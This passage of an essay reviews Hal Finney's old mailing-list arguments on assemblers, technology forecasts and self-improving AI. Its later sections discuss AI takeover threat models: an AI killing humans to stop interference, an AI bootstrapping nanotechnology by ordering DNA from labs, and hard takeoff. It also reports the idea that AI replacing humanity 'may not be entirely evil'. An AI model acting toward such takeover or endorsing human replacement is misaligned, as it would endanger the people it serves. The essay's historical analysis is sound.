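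In *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, a Usenet discussion, Finney (1996) objected to the prize's requirement that an adder produce its output as bumps. An electronic adder of the right size would fail without a clumsy mechanical output, even though Drexler had never claimed that mechanical computers would outperform electronic ones. Another participant defended the rule, arguing that an assembler's controller has to move something and that the prize should not go to an advance in electronics that brought assemblers no closer. Finney answered that a computer needs to convert its signals into motion only once, at the end, and not in every adder.

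He also thought the rules assumed that nanotechnology would come from probe microscopes, which would let researchers make a few dozen devices and no more. The arm would be a useful stepping stone only in that case. As a test of skill it was an arbitrary choice, since a team able to build it could build almost anything of that size, such as a scale model of the Eiffel Tower. If nanotechnology came out of biotechnology instead, mass production would come first and the prize would matter little. Finney worried that the prize might draw research toward probe microscopes, which he considered the less promising route.

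By August 1997 Finney had created a claim about the prize on the Foresight Exchange, an online game in which players bet on future events. The game was unconnected with the institute and grew out of Hanson's proposal for "idea futures". Players were to bet on when somebody would win the prize. Finney expected that winning would take something stiffer than protein, probably a material like diamond. He guessed that a protein arm would wobble by more than a tenth of a nanometre and that a protein adder might not fit. The ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, is about 25 nm across, so only eight would fit in the adder's cube if stacked in rows. A simple adder needs 94 logic gates, which leaves each gate a space about 11 nm wide. These sizes support Finney's doubt about the adder, but he was wrong to suppose that ribosomes have no moving parts. Biologists later found that their two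 halves rotate against each other as they work.

Players put the date at around 2025 to 2030, but only a dozen shares changed hands every couple of months, so the estimate reflects very few people's opinions. Finney fit the date into a scenario in which simple nanotechnology arrived in the late 2010s and the diamond-like kind ten years later. The Foresight Institute's page *Feynman Prizes* lists winners of its smaller annual prizes up to 2025 and describes the Grand Prize as "yet to be claimed." The period the players predicted has not ended, but the first stage of Finney's scenario did not happen on schedule.

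### The missing parts of the design

The best-known scientific attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In August 2001 Finney sent the list excerpts from Smalley's article in *Scientific American*. Smalley argued that a bond depends on all the nearby atoms, so an assembler would have to control each of them as well as the one it was adding. If each atom needed its own arm, the arms would not fit, because the site is about one nanometre across and the arms are themselves made of atoms. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often stick to the arm carrying it and not come off in the right place. He concluded that such machines were impossible.

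Finney remarked at the time that Smalley had said nothing new. In March 2004, he told the list that with so many prominent scientists calling assemblers impossible, the burden of proof now lay with supporters. He wrote, "It's not enough any more to say, tell us why it won't work." Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, rejected this description two days later in *To: Hal Finney Re: Nano-assembler feasibility* (Phoenix, 2004). He said that supporters were asking critics to find the error in published work, especially *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, and that nobody was reviewing it properly.

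Finney asked whether an assembler, together with its supporting equipment, could build all its own parts. He set aside bootstrapping, the question of how to make those parts with today's tools, which he thought was harder. Designers had drawn bearings, struts and cables, but he had not seen them specify the tool tips that would do the building, how the machine would swap tips, or the order of steps for making each component. A design that included these would let supporters answer Smalley's objection, that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky, by showing that the fingers fitted and let go at each step.

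Phoenix conceded that self-replication had no full answer yet. He was much more confident about bootstrapping. He thought it might take little more than "knocking together" a probe that could copy the motions of an assembler's tip, since engineers could already make three-dimensional structures as small as 20 nm. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler, so Finney judged the difficulty more accurately.

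The most technical part of their exchange was about diamond. Finney accepted that existing designs for tool tips could plausibly add carbon to a large diamond. Every site on a flat crystal face looks like its neighbour, so repeating one motion will cover the surface. Each kind of face needs its own procedure because the spacings between its atoms differ. But a small machine part has no large uniform faces, and Finney concluded that each of its atoms would need "a customized assembly procedure." Phoenix admitted he could not prove it, but he expected most of the customizing to involve changing numbers in the control software, perhaps with one tool for surfaces, one for edges and one for corners.

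If Phoenix was right, the hardware problem is manageable, but every customized step still has to work. If a part has 10,000 atoms and each placement fails once in 10,000 tries, only about 37% of the parts will come out perfect without error correction. Neither man discussed error rates in this exchange, though a finished design would have to account for them.

Finney expected the problem Smalley raised about fingers to be worst when the machine gripped a part or joined the first two pieces of a new one. He wanted to see a way of making diamond that did not begin with a slab of diamond. Phoenix replied that gripping a finished part involves no delicate chemical reaction, and that the part can be bigger than the fingers. For joining the first pieces, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had suggested building the part on a slab and splitting it off at the end. These are good but limited answers.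 Merkle's method avoids starting from nothing, but it adds a step that somebody would have to show could work.

Finney knew of one paper that seriously tried to show how an assembler could make its own parts. Merkle's *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler* (1997) covers only a machine that builds stiff structures of carbon and hydrogen. It proposes a set of reactions using nine tool tips and several intermediate ones, some of which are not completely defined. Finney admired the attempt but found the assembler sketchy. He also noticed that the reactions needed up to four arms to meet at one very small site, more arms than Drexler had ever drawn on an assembler. Phoenix answered that the paper was "the first attempt, not the last hope," and that Merkle thought two arms with some fixtures would probably be enough.

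Smalley's claim of impossibility was too strong. Enzymes control reactions precisely without a separate finger for every atom, and in 2008 a group in Japan used a probe to swap single atoms between its tip and a surface, which would not have worked if atoms always stuck to the tip. Finney's complaint was narrower and has held up better. Phoenix's own *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a plan for a whole factory, assumes "that some such chemistry is possible in practice." Freitas and Merkle continued the work Finney wanted, summarizing an assembler design in 2004 and publishing a set of tools for building diamond in 2008. But the 2008 paper was about what a scanning probe could do in a vacuum, a more modest goal than a machine that copies itself.

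Finney ended with a second circular problem, about funding. Nobody would fund a large project without knowing it would succeed, which required a detailed design, which only a large project could produce. He saw no way out except years of work on one problem at a time. Phoenix proposed that governments pay researchers to try to disprove molecular manufacturing, and spend more each time they failed, since each failure would make the technology and its dangers more likely. That would be cheaper than a development programme. But a failed attempt at disproof is informative only if competent people tried hard, and Phoenix had complained that such people were ignoring the subject.

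### Funding without assemblers

In another post to the list, which the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Nanoscale tech vs. Mechanosynthesis*, Finney described a "backlash" against Drexler's programme. The institute had more or less declared victory once governments began funding nanotechnology. But the funded researchers worked on biotechnology, fine particles and tiny machines made by existing methods, and they were "trying to build a firewall" between themselves and Drexler. Finney wanted the institute to remind people that the field involved more than "ultra-fine powders for smoother paint." He thought nanotechnology grants should not go to work that brought assemblers no closer.

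This does not fit well with his 1997 recommendation of biotechnology, which he favoured because every stage would yield products that industry would pay for. A company that makes money from sensors or powders has no particular reason to keep working towards an assembler.

As of 2025–26, researchers can move individual atoms with probes, build intricate shapes out of DNA and design new proteins by computer, but they have no general-purpose machine that builds products atom by atom. The Foresight Institute gave David Baker a Feynman Prize in 2004 for computational protein design, and he won a Nobel Prize for it twenty years later. The 2025 Feynman Prizes went to Ben Feringa, a chemist known for molecular motors, and Nicola Marzari, for theoretical and computational work (*Ben wins the Feynman Prize*, Feringa's website, December 2025). Finney's preferred route has produced much useful science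 but not yet an assembler.

### Always twenty years away

In October 1997 Finney told Yudkowsky that the singularity, too, "stays about 20-30 years in the future." He explained that people can guess what technology will do over the next ten years but have no idea what it will do beyond twenty, so they predict breakthroughs just past the point where anyone could contradict them.

Finney challenged Yudkowsky to show that anybody in 1980 had expected the singularity in 2035, 55 years ahead. Yudkowsky replied from memory that around 1980 the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that date for human-level AI. Finney cited Moravec's 1988 book, which forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, or 22 and 42 years ahead. He also cited a 1966 story by Vinge that, according to its notes, put enhanced intelligence in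 1984, 18 years ahead. These examples range from 18 to 42 years, so they fit Finney's rule only loosely.

Forecasts on the Foresight Exchange do not fit the twenty-year pattern well either. In August 1997 its players expected the Grand Prize in 2025–2030, 28 to 33 years away. In January 1999 Finney gave the game's consensus for nanotechnology as the early 2020s. If he meant the same claim, the expected date had moved several years earlier in seventeen months, whereas a forecast that always stayed the same distance away would have moved later.

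Nuclear fusion, one of his examples in 1999, fits better. He said it had been twenty years away since the 1950s. Turchi (2022), who had spent sixty years in plasma physics, recalled in *Fusion power's future* that the wait had grown longer. The reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old and twenty years away when they were twenty years old, so the expected date moved back two years for every year of work.

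Yudkowsky distinguished wild optimism, such as the Jupiter mission in the film *2001*, from extrapolating measured rates of progress. Finney replied that extrapolating the greatest speed or height humans had reached, up to about 1970, would also have put people at Jupiter by 2000. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extrapolated such a curve and found that human speed should become infinite in 1982. But the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 40,000 km/h in 1969, and nobody had gone faster by 1982.

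Growth curves can also mislead because people switch to other technologies. In September 1999 Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, extrapolated the growth of silicon chip production and calculated that humanity could surround the Sun with microprocessors within 300 years. Finney replied that extrapolating the growth in the use of horses in the nineteenth century would have shown that we could do the same with their dung. He expected some other technology to replace silicon within decades. He did not rule out engineering on that scale, but he thought the growth rate of one product was a poor guide to when it would happen.

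### How his own forecasts did

Finney made his most testable forecast in the October 1997 exchange with Yudkowsky, when he predicted "a big wall in computer technology" within ten years. As a test, he noted that Moore's law implied five doublings of performance per dollar by 2007, a 32-fold gain, and wrote, "I don't think it will happen."

Computer performance per dollar did grow well over 32-fold between 1997 and 2007. Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture puts the growth of single-processor performance at about 52% a year up to 2003 and 23% a year afterwards. Six years at the first rate and four at the second multiply performance by about 28. By 2007 an ordinary desktop chip also had two processors, and the computer cost much less than its 1997 counterpart, which raised the gain per dollar further.

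Finney was partly right. Speed gains in single processors slowed sharply around 2003, when faster clocks began to produce more heat than chips could get rid of, and silicon had no commercial rival within the decade. But he was wrong to dismiss parallel processing, one of the remedies on Yudkowsky's list, as irrelevant to the limits he had in mind. It did not remove those limits, but putting several processors on a chip helped manufacturers keep improving the performance buyers got for their money. Finney does not seem to have held the forecast very firmly, since eleven months later, in Hanson's debate, he relied on decades of Moore's law to argue that computers would overtake human brainpower.

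Finney made broader forecasts in January 1999, when the list was trading scenarios for the next few decades. Billy Brown had suggested that a self-improving AI might become superintelligent between 2010 and 2030. Finney predicted that nanotechnology would "keep running into problems which will keep it 20 years away," and that AI would stay on the horizon too. He pointed out that the real surprise of recent years had been the internet, which few people had been waiting for. He thought the next surprise might come from biotechnology, perhaps a way to prevent ageing, and he mentioned "Immortality in a pill by, say, 2015." The archived copy breaks off mid-sentence there, so it is unclear how likely he thought the pill was.

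He was right about nanotechnology in Drexler's sense. He was also right about AI for more than a decade, until systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems came into everyday use. Biotechnology brought surprises such as CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the mRNA vaccines of 2020, but no pill against ageing had arrived by 2015. Sandberg had warned on the same day that a new drug would probably need a decade of testing before anyone could sell it. On that schedule, someone would have had to discover the pill by about 2005.

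In February 2000 Finney examined how fast life expectancy was rising, and the figures made such a pill seem less likely. He found gains of 0.1 to 0.3 years per calendar year over recent decades, and judged that it would take "a major new breakthrough" to push the rate towards a full year per calendar year. American life expectancy at birth rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2015, a gain of about 0.13 years per calendar year, near the bottom of his range.

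## Self-improving AI and whether it would be dangerous

Finney distrusted forecasts about AI as much as forecasts about nanotechnology. In his 1996 reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s but there had been almost no progress. He called AI and uploading "very uncertain in the time frame of three decades." He did accept that engineers were already using fast computers to design faster ones, and he thought this feedback loop explained why computing power grew exponentially. But people still did most of the thinking in that loop, whereas Yudkowsky expected an AI to redesign itself to become more capable, without people involved.

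Finney doubted that hardware was the main obstacle. In October 1996 he asked the list how long it would take to write a program that could pass for human in conversation, given an infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory. The few who answered thought it might take only days. When Finney repeated the puzzle a year later, he still found it hard to say what the first program should be. You could run Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete and reproduce, and wait for something clever to evolve. But the result might be so complicated that it took years to study, and perhaps it would contain minds that you could not recognise.

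Finney was right that speed alone is not enough. The code that trains a modern language model is fairly short, but researchers took decades to find the method. The method also needs vast amounts of human writing, which the genie did not supply.

### Better at what?

In September 1998, during Hanson's debate, Finney asked whether superhuman intelligence was a well-defined goal. He argued that if each machine designs a better one, the new machine has to be better at something besides designing its successor. IQ tests might work at first, but the machines would outgrow them and then have to write tests for minds smarter than their own. Finney also worried that one of the machines might develop a hobby and direct its successors' skills toward "the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams."

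He also suggested that intelligence might just be a search through possible solutions. If a planner considers ten options at every step, each further step it looks ahead takes ten times as much computing, so a machine ten times faster can look only one step further ahead.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that a self-improving AI would rework itself one module at a time rather than design successors from scratch. Each module would have a simple test, such as its speed or whether it could beat the chess computer Deep Blue. This answer works well for the modules but less well for the whole mind, which could improve on every test and still get worse at something nobody had tested. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals left alone until it passed human intelligence, after which "we'll just have to rely on it not to make such dumb mistakes." Here he conceded Finney's worry about the anagrams. He also hoped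 that quantum computers would cope with exponential searches, but they help less than he supposed. In a search with no structure to exploit, they cut N steps to roughly the square root of N, so the planner could look twice as far ahead but would soon face the same problem.

In May 2000, Finney challenged Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI a "codic cortex", a component that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives images. Finney compared it to the watchmakers in a science-fiction novel, animals that instinctively improve a coffee maker without having tasted coffee. He argued that improving a device requires knowing what it is for, so the component could do little more than existing software that tidies up code. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky answered that the codic cortex would only notice features of code and would not turn goals into designs. This makes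 the component more plausible, but the rest of the AI then has to supply the understanding Finney asked for.

### The threat to bomb laboratories

By the autumn of 2000, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he described a route to the singularity through an AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He wanted it to be a reliably benevolent "Friendly AI". Before letting it go ahead, he intended to watch how its goals behaved, test it on ambiguous cases, and see it change its own philosophy or design at least once without losing its friendliness.

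Eugene Leitl, a subscriber interested in molecular circuitry, thought nobody should take that risk. In *Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), Yudkowsky quoted him as saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. Leitl reasoned that a mistaken strike would kill some researchers, but that everyone would die if the researchers were wrong about the danger. Yudkowsky answered that a mistaken strike could also doom the planet by leaving it exposed to grey goo (runaway nanotechnology that consumes everything). Leitl thought the danger was several decades away and was not calling for immediate action. He also wanted people to settle beyond Earth as insurance.

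Yudkowsky proposed trusting the engineers instead. He expected that one group would create one mind, and that voting or coercion would only lower the chance of a good outcome. Hanson called this "the Spock theory of who to trust", because Yudkowsky trusted scientists to be benevolent but thought people's emotions could make wider decision-making untrustworthy.

### Five assumptions

Finney answered Leitl on 2 October. The archived copy of his post has lost its sender line, but Samantha Atkins and J. R. Molloy replied the same day and both attributed it to him. Leitl feared an AI produced by evolutionary techniques, in which programs vary and compete and the most successful ones reproduce. Finney wrote that to get from there to the death of humanity, you had to assume that:

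1. the process would produce an AI at all;
2. the AI would not hit a bottleneck as it improved itself;
3. it would want to wipe out humans;
4. it would succeed;
5. this would be a bad thing.

Finney argued against the first by pointing to decades of failure to reach anything near human intelligence. Leitl thought evolution was the only method likely to produce complex and adaptable software. But the institute's director, Brian Atkins, said it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, so doubts about that method were irrelevant to Yudkowsky's project.

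Finney suggested that even an evolved AI might be friendly or find people useful. He mentioned a Greg Bear novel in which hidden superintelligences run the Earth behind a lively human society. But an AI could be dangerous without wanting anyone dead. According to Yudkowsky, Marvin Minsky remarked at about this time that an AI told to solve a famous mathematical problem might wipe us out to stop us from interfering. Finney's third assumption is therefore stronger than Leitl's fear required.

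An AI that wanted to kill everyone would still need the means. Finney wrote that "super-intelligence is not omnipotence", and he thought history and evolution offered many cases where the cleverer side did not win. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described how an AI without hands might build molecular nanotechnology. It would work out how to predict the shapes of proteins, email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and build with the proteins they made. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon after an AI solved protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020, and nanotechnology of this kind has not followed. This does not refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool that cannot plan a project, but the remaining steps are evidently harder than Yudkowsky implied.

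Finney gave no probabilities. If each of the first four assumptions had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true. That is a poor basis for a nuclear strike, since Finney thought you would have to be "awfully sure of yourself" to take such action, but it is also far too high a risk of extinction to ignore. The assumptions are not really independent, because an AI that improved itself very quickly would be harder to stop and would need people less. Hanson expected AIs to grow slowly enough to learn to return our kindness, while Leitl thought that fast-growing ones would treat us as scaffolding.

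### "May not be entirely evil"

Finney added the fifth assumption almost as an afterthought. He saw a difference between mindless grey goo wiping out humanity and "an expanding, curious, exploratory new super-intelligent life form" replacing it. He argued that people justify destroying less advanced creatures for the sake of more advanced ones whenever they eat. Viewed from far enough away, he wrote, replacing humanity with something much more intelligent and conscious "may not be entirely evil." He immediately added, "I don't say it should happen," and offered the idea only for consideration.

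Samantha Atkins replied that humans are already an expanding, curious and exploratory form of life, and that it would be more chauvinistic to discard every earlier form because a faster one had arrived. She accepted that humanity might transform itself, but called its destruction "as bad as it gets." She also rejected the comparison with eating, pointing out that some people become vegans because they find killing higher animals barbaric. She asked what framework could let anyone step completely outside humanity and judge its end acceptable. Hanson, whose view was closer to Finney's, wrote a week later that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer.

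Atkins was right about eating, which shows only what people do. Her last question is a weaker objection, because people can value minds unlike their own without giving up human values. Finney's own 1998 post raises a bigger problem. In it he had pictured a line of machines devoted to something like anagrams, but he now assumed that the successor would be curious and conscious. If a superintelligence could turn out like those machines, its intelligence alone does not make it a worthy replacement, and even a worthy one would not excuse killing the people already alive.

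### Could an average mind improve itself?

Finney argued against a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, mainly by doubting the second assumption. He asked whether an ordinary person with an IQ of 100 could contribute much to a project that had already produced human-level AI. In another post that day, he said such a person was "self-evidently not smart enough" to work out how to build AI, or somebody would have done it years ago. He concluded that self-improvement could not take off until people had built a superhuman AI on their own.

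This argument proves too much, because the researchers who had failed to build AI were mostly far above average. If their failure showed that a mind with an IQ of 100 could not help, it would show the same of the best human minds. Improving a working AI may also be much easier than inventing the first one. Samantha Atkins did not see the point of the argument, since advanced technology never comes from average people. Leitl objected that evolution is "dirt stupid" and still produced us. But evolution took billions of years, so his example gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

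Yudkowsky had already given a better reply in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), which answered More's commentary for Hanson's debate. He argued that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, and would therefore program much better than people do. An AI might instead reach human ability overall by making up for missing human skills with strengths elsewhere. Its overall ability would then be a poor guide to its skill at AI research, which is the skill that matters here.

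Speed and copying help less if the AI is only average at everything. A thousand people who cannot understand an algorithm will not understand it by working together or thinking faster. Copying helps more once an AI matches one good researcher, because its owners can duplicate it immediately, as Hanson had imagined with uploads. Even then, some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that Intel had not simply hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast. Faster thinking would shorten such a sequence unless experiments held it up. He pointed out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits their progress, while physicists schedule every minute on a particle accelerator. By then he expected most of an AI's gains to come from better algorithms, and no longer thought that faster hardware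 would matter much.

### Could a mind outgrow its own understanding?

Finney also argued that smarter brains are more complex. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, a smarter mind would find it harder to see how to improve itself, and progress would "fizzle out." Molloy said this made no sense, because a smarter brain is also better at seeing improvements. But Finney had allowed for that, and was asking whether complexity or intelligence would grow faster.

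If he was right, a self-improving mind would improve more and more slowly, as a simple model shows. Suppose a mind improves at a rate equal to its ability divided by its complexity, and its complexity grows as the square of its ability. A mind twice as able then improves half as fast, and each doubling of ability takes four times as long as the one before. Improvement never stops, but after a few doublings it is too slow to matter much.

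Yudkowsky expected less even progress. In 1998 he told Hanson that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to produce the next gain or does not, so the AI should alternate between bottlenecks and sudden leaps. For example, a crude first AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old level of thinking would need only 1% of the machine, leaving the other 99% free for something better. He admitted that an AI might stall at the human level, but guessed that this could last ten years at most.

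Hanson objected that people make the big, easy improvements first and that most later growth comes from many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted this for the last 50,000 years of human evolution but thought that over longer periods evolution, like AI research, had advanced through occasional breakthroughs.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two units. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *k* is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round after the first adds 117 times as much as the first. Finney's argument amounts to the claim that *k* falls below one as a mind grows more complex.

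Yudkowsky's main evidence against this was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each further improvement in our ancestors' brains, as it should have if such gains were getting much harder. But natural selection works by trial and error, without any understanding of the brain, so the difficulty Finney described does not apply to it. The example still weakens Finney's argument, because an AI could use trial and error too. Developers today only partly understand how the neural networks they train work, yet the networks still improve. An AI that no longer understands its own design can still try changes and keep the ones that work, although it will know less about their other effects.

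### Turing Police

Finney's other post of 2 October answered Brian Atkins, who had said that no "Turing Police" would be hunting down AIs in the next twenty years. The name comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which these police stop AIs from becoming too capable. Finney thought superhuman AI could easily take more than twenty years, since nanotechnology might be late, computers might stop getting faster, software improved slowly and AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He expected gradual progress, with companies using each improvement immediately. The public would therefore know roughly what AI could do, and would be arguing about its dangers long before it became superhuman.

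The computer scientist Bill Joy had recently warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Finney thought that more such warnings would follow, and that people might well create Turing Police if they came to fear AI more than they valued it.

Brian Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public, and thought a government was extremely unlikely to outlaw software that had already become a huge market. He also asked how anyone could monitor every line of code programmers typed. Finney answered that he was "predicting, not recommending." He expected any secret projects to be small and slow, because hiding from the authorities would make them far harder to run than open-source projects, and only people devoted to AI as a cause would keep working for such a distant reward.

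By June 2002 Leitl and Yudkowsky were arguing again, this time about a ban on self-improving AI. Yudkowsky objected that restrictions would slow universities before companies, and democracies before rogue states. Finney thought both men were wrong to assume that AI would make significant progress soon. He pointed to recent publicity about the failures of Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down facts. He also said that, as far as he knew, mainstream researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He wrote that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might bring much more severe challenges "long before AI becomes a threat."

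### The forecasts in 2026

Finney's prediction of a public debate has come true. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies did sell each improvement as it came, and twenty years passed without superhuman AI. Brian Atkins has so far been right that governments would not outlaw so large a market. Finney's forecast about secret projects is untested because there has been no ban.

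It is harder to judge his claim that self-improvement could not take off until people had built a superhuman AI. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and help with the research, although they still lack many human skills. An AI with uneven abilities, of the kind Yudkowsky described in 1998, can therefore help develop its successors. But people still take part in that work, and Finney's claim was about a takeoff, not about whether AI could help.

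Finney's 1998 question about who would judge the improvements also still matters. Yudkowsky answered with a clear test for each part, which suits code that a computer can run and check but is harder to apply when the task is to find a new research idea.

The order in which Finney ranked threats in 2002 was mostly wrong. AI has become a serious concern while assemblers still do not exist. Brain implants let some paralysed people control computers, but they do not make anyone more intelligent. His order holds up better for biotechnology, since laboratories could alter dangerous viruses well before AI systems could do much research.
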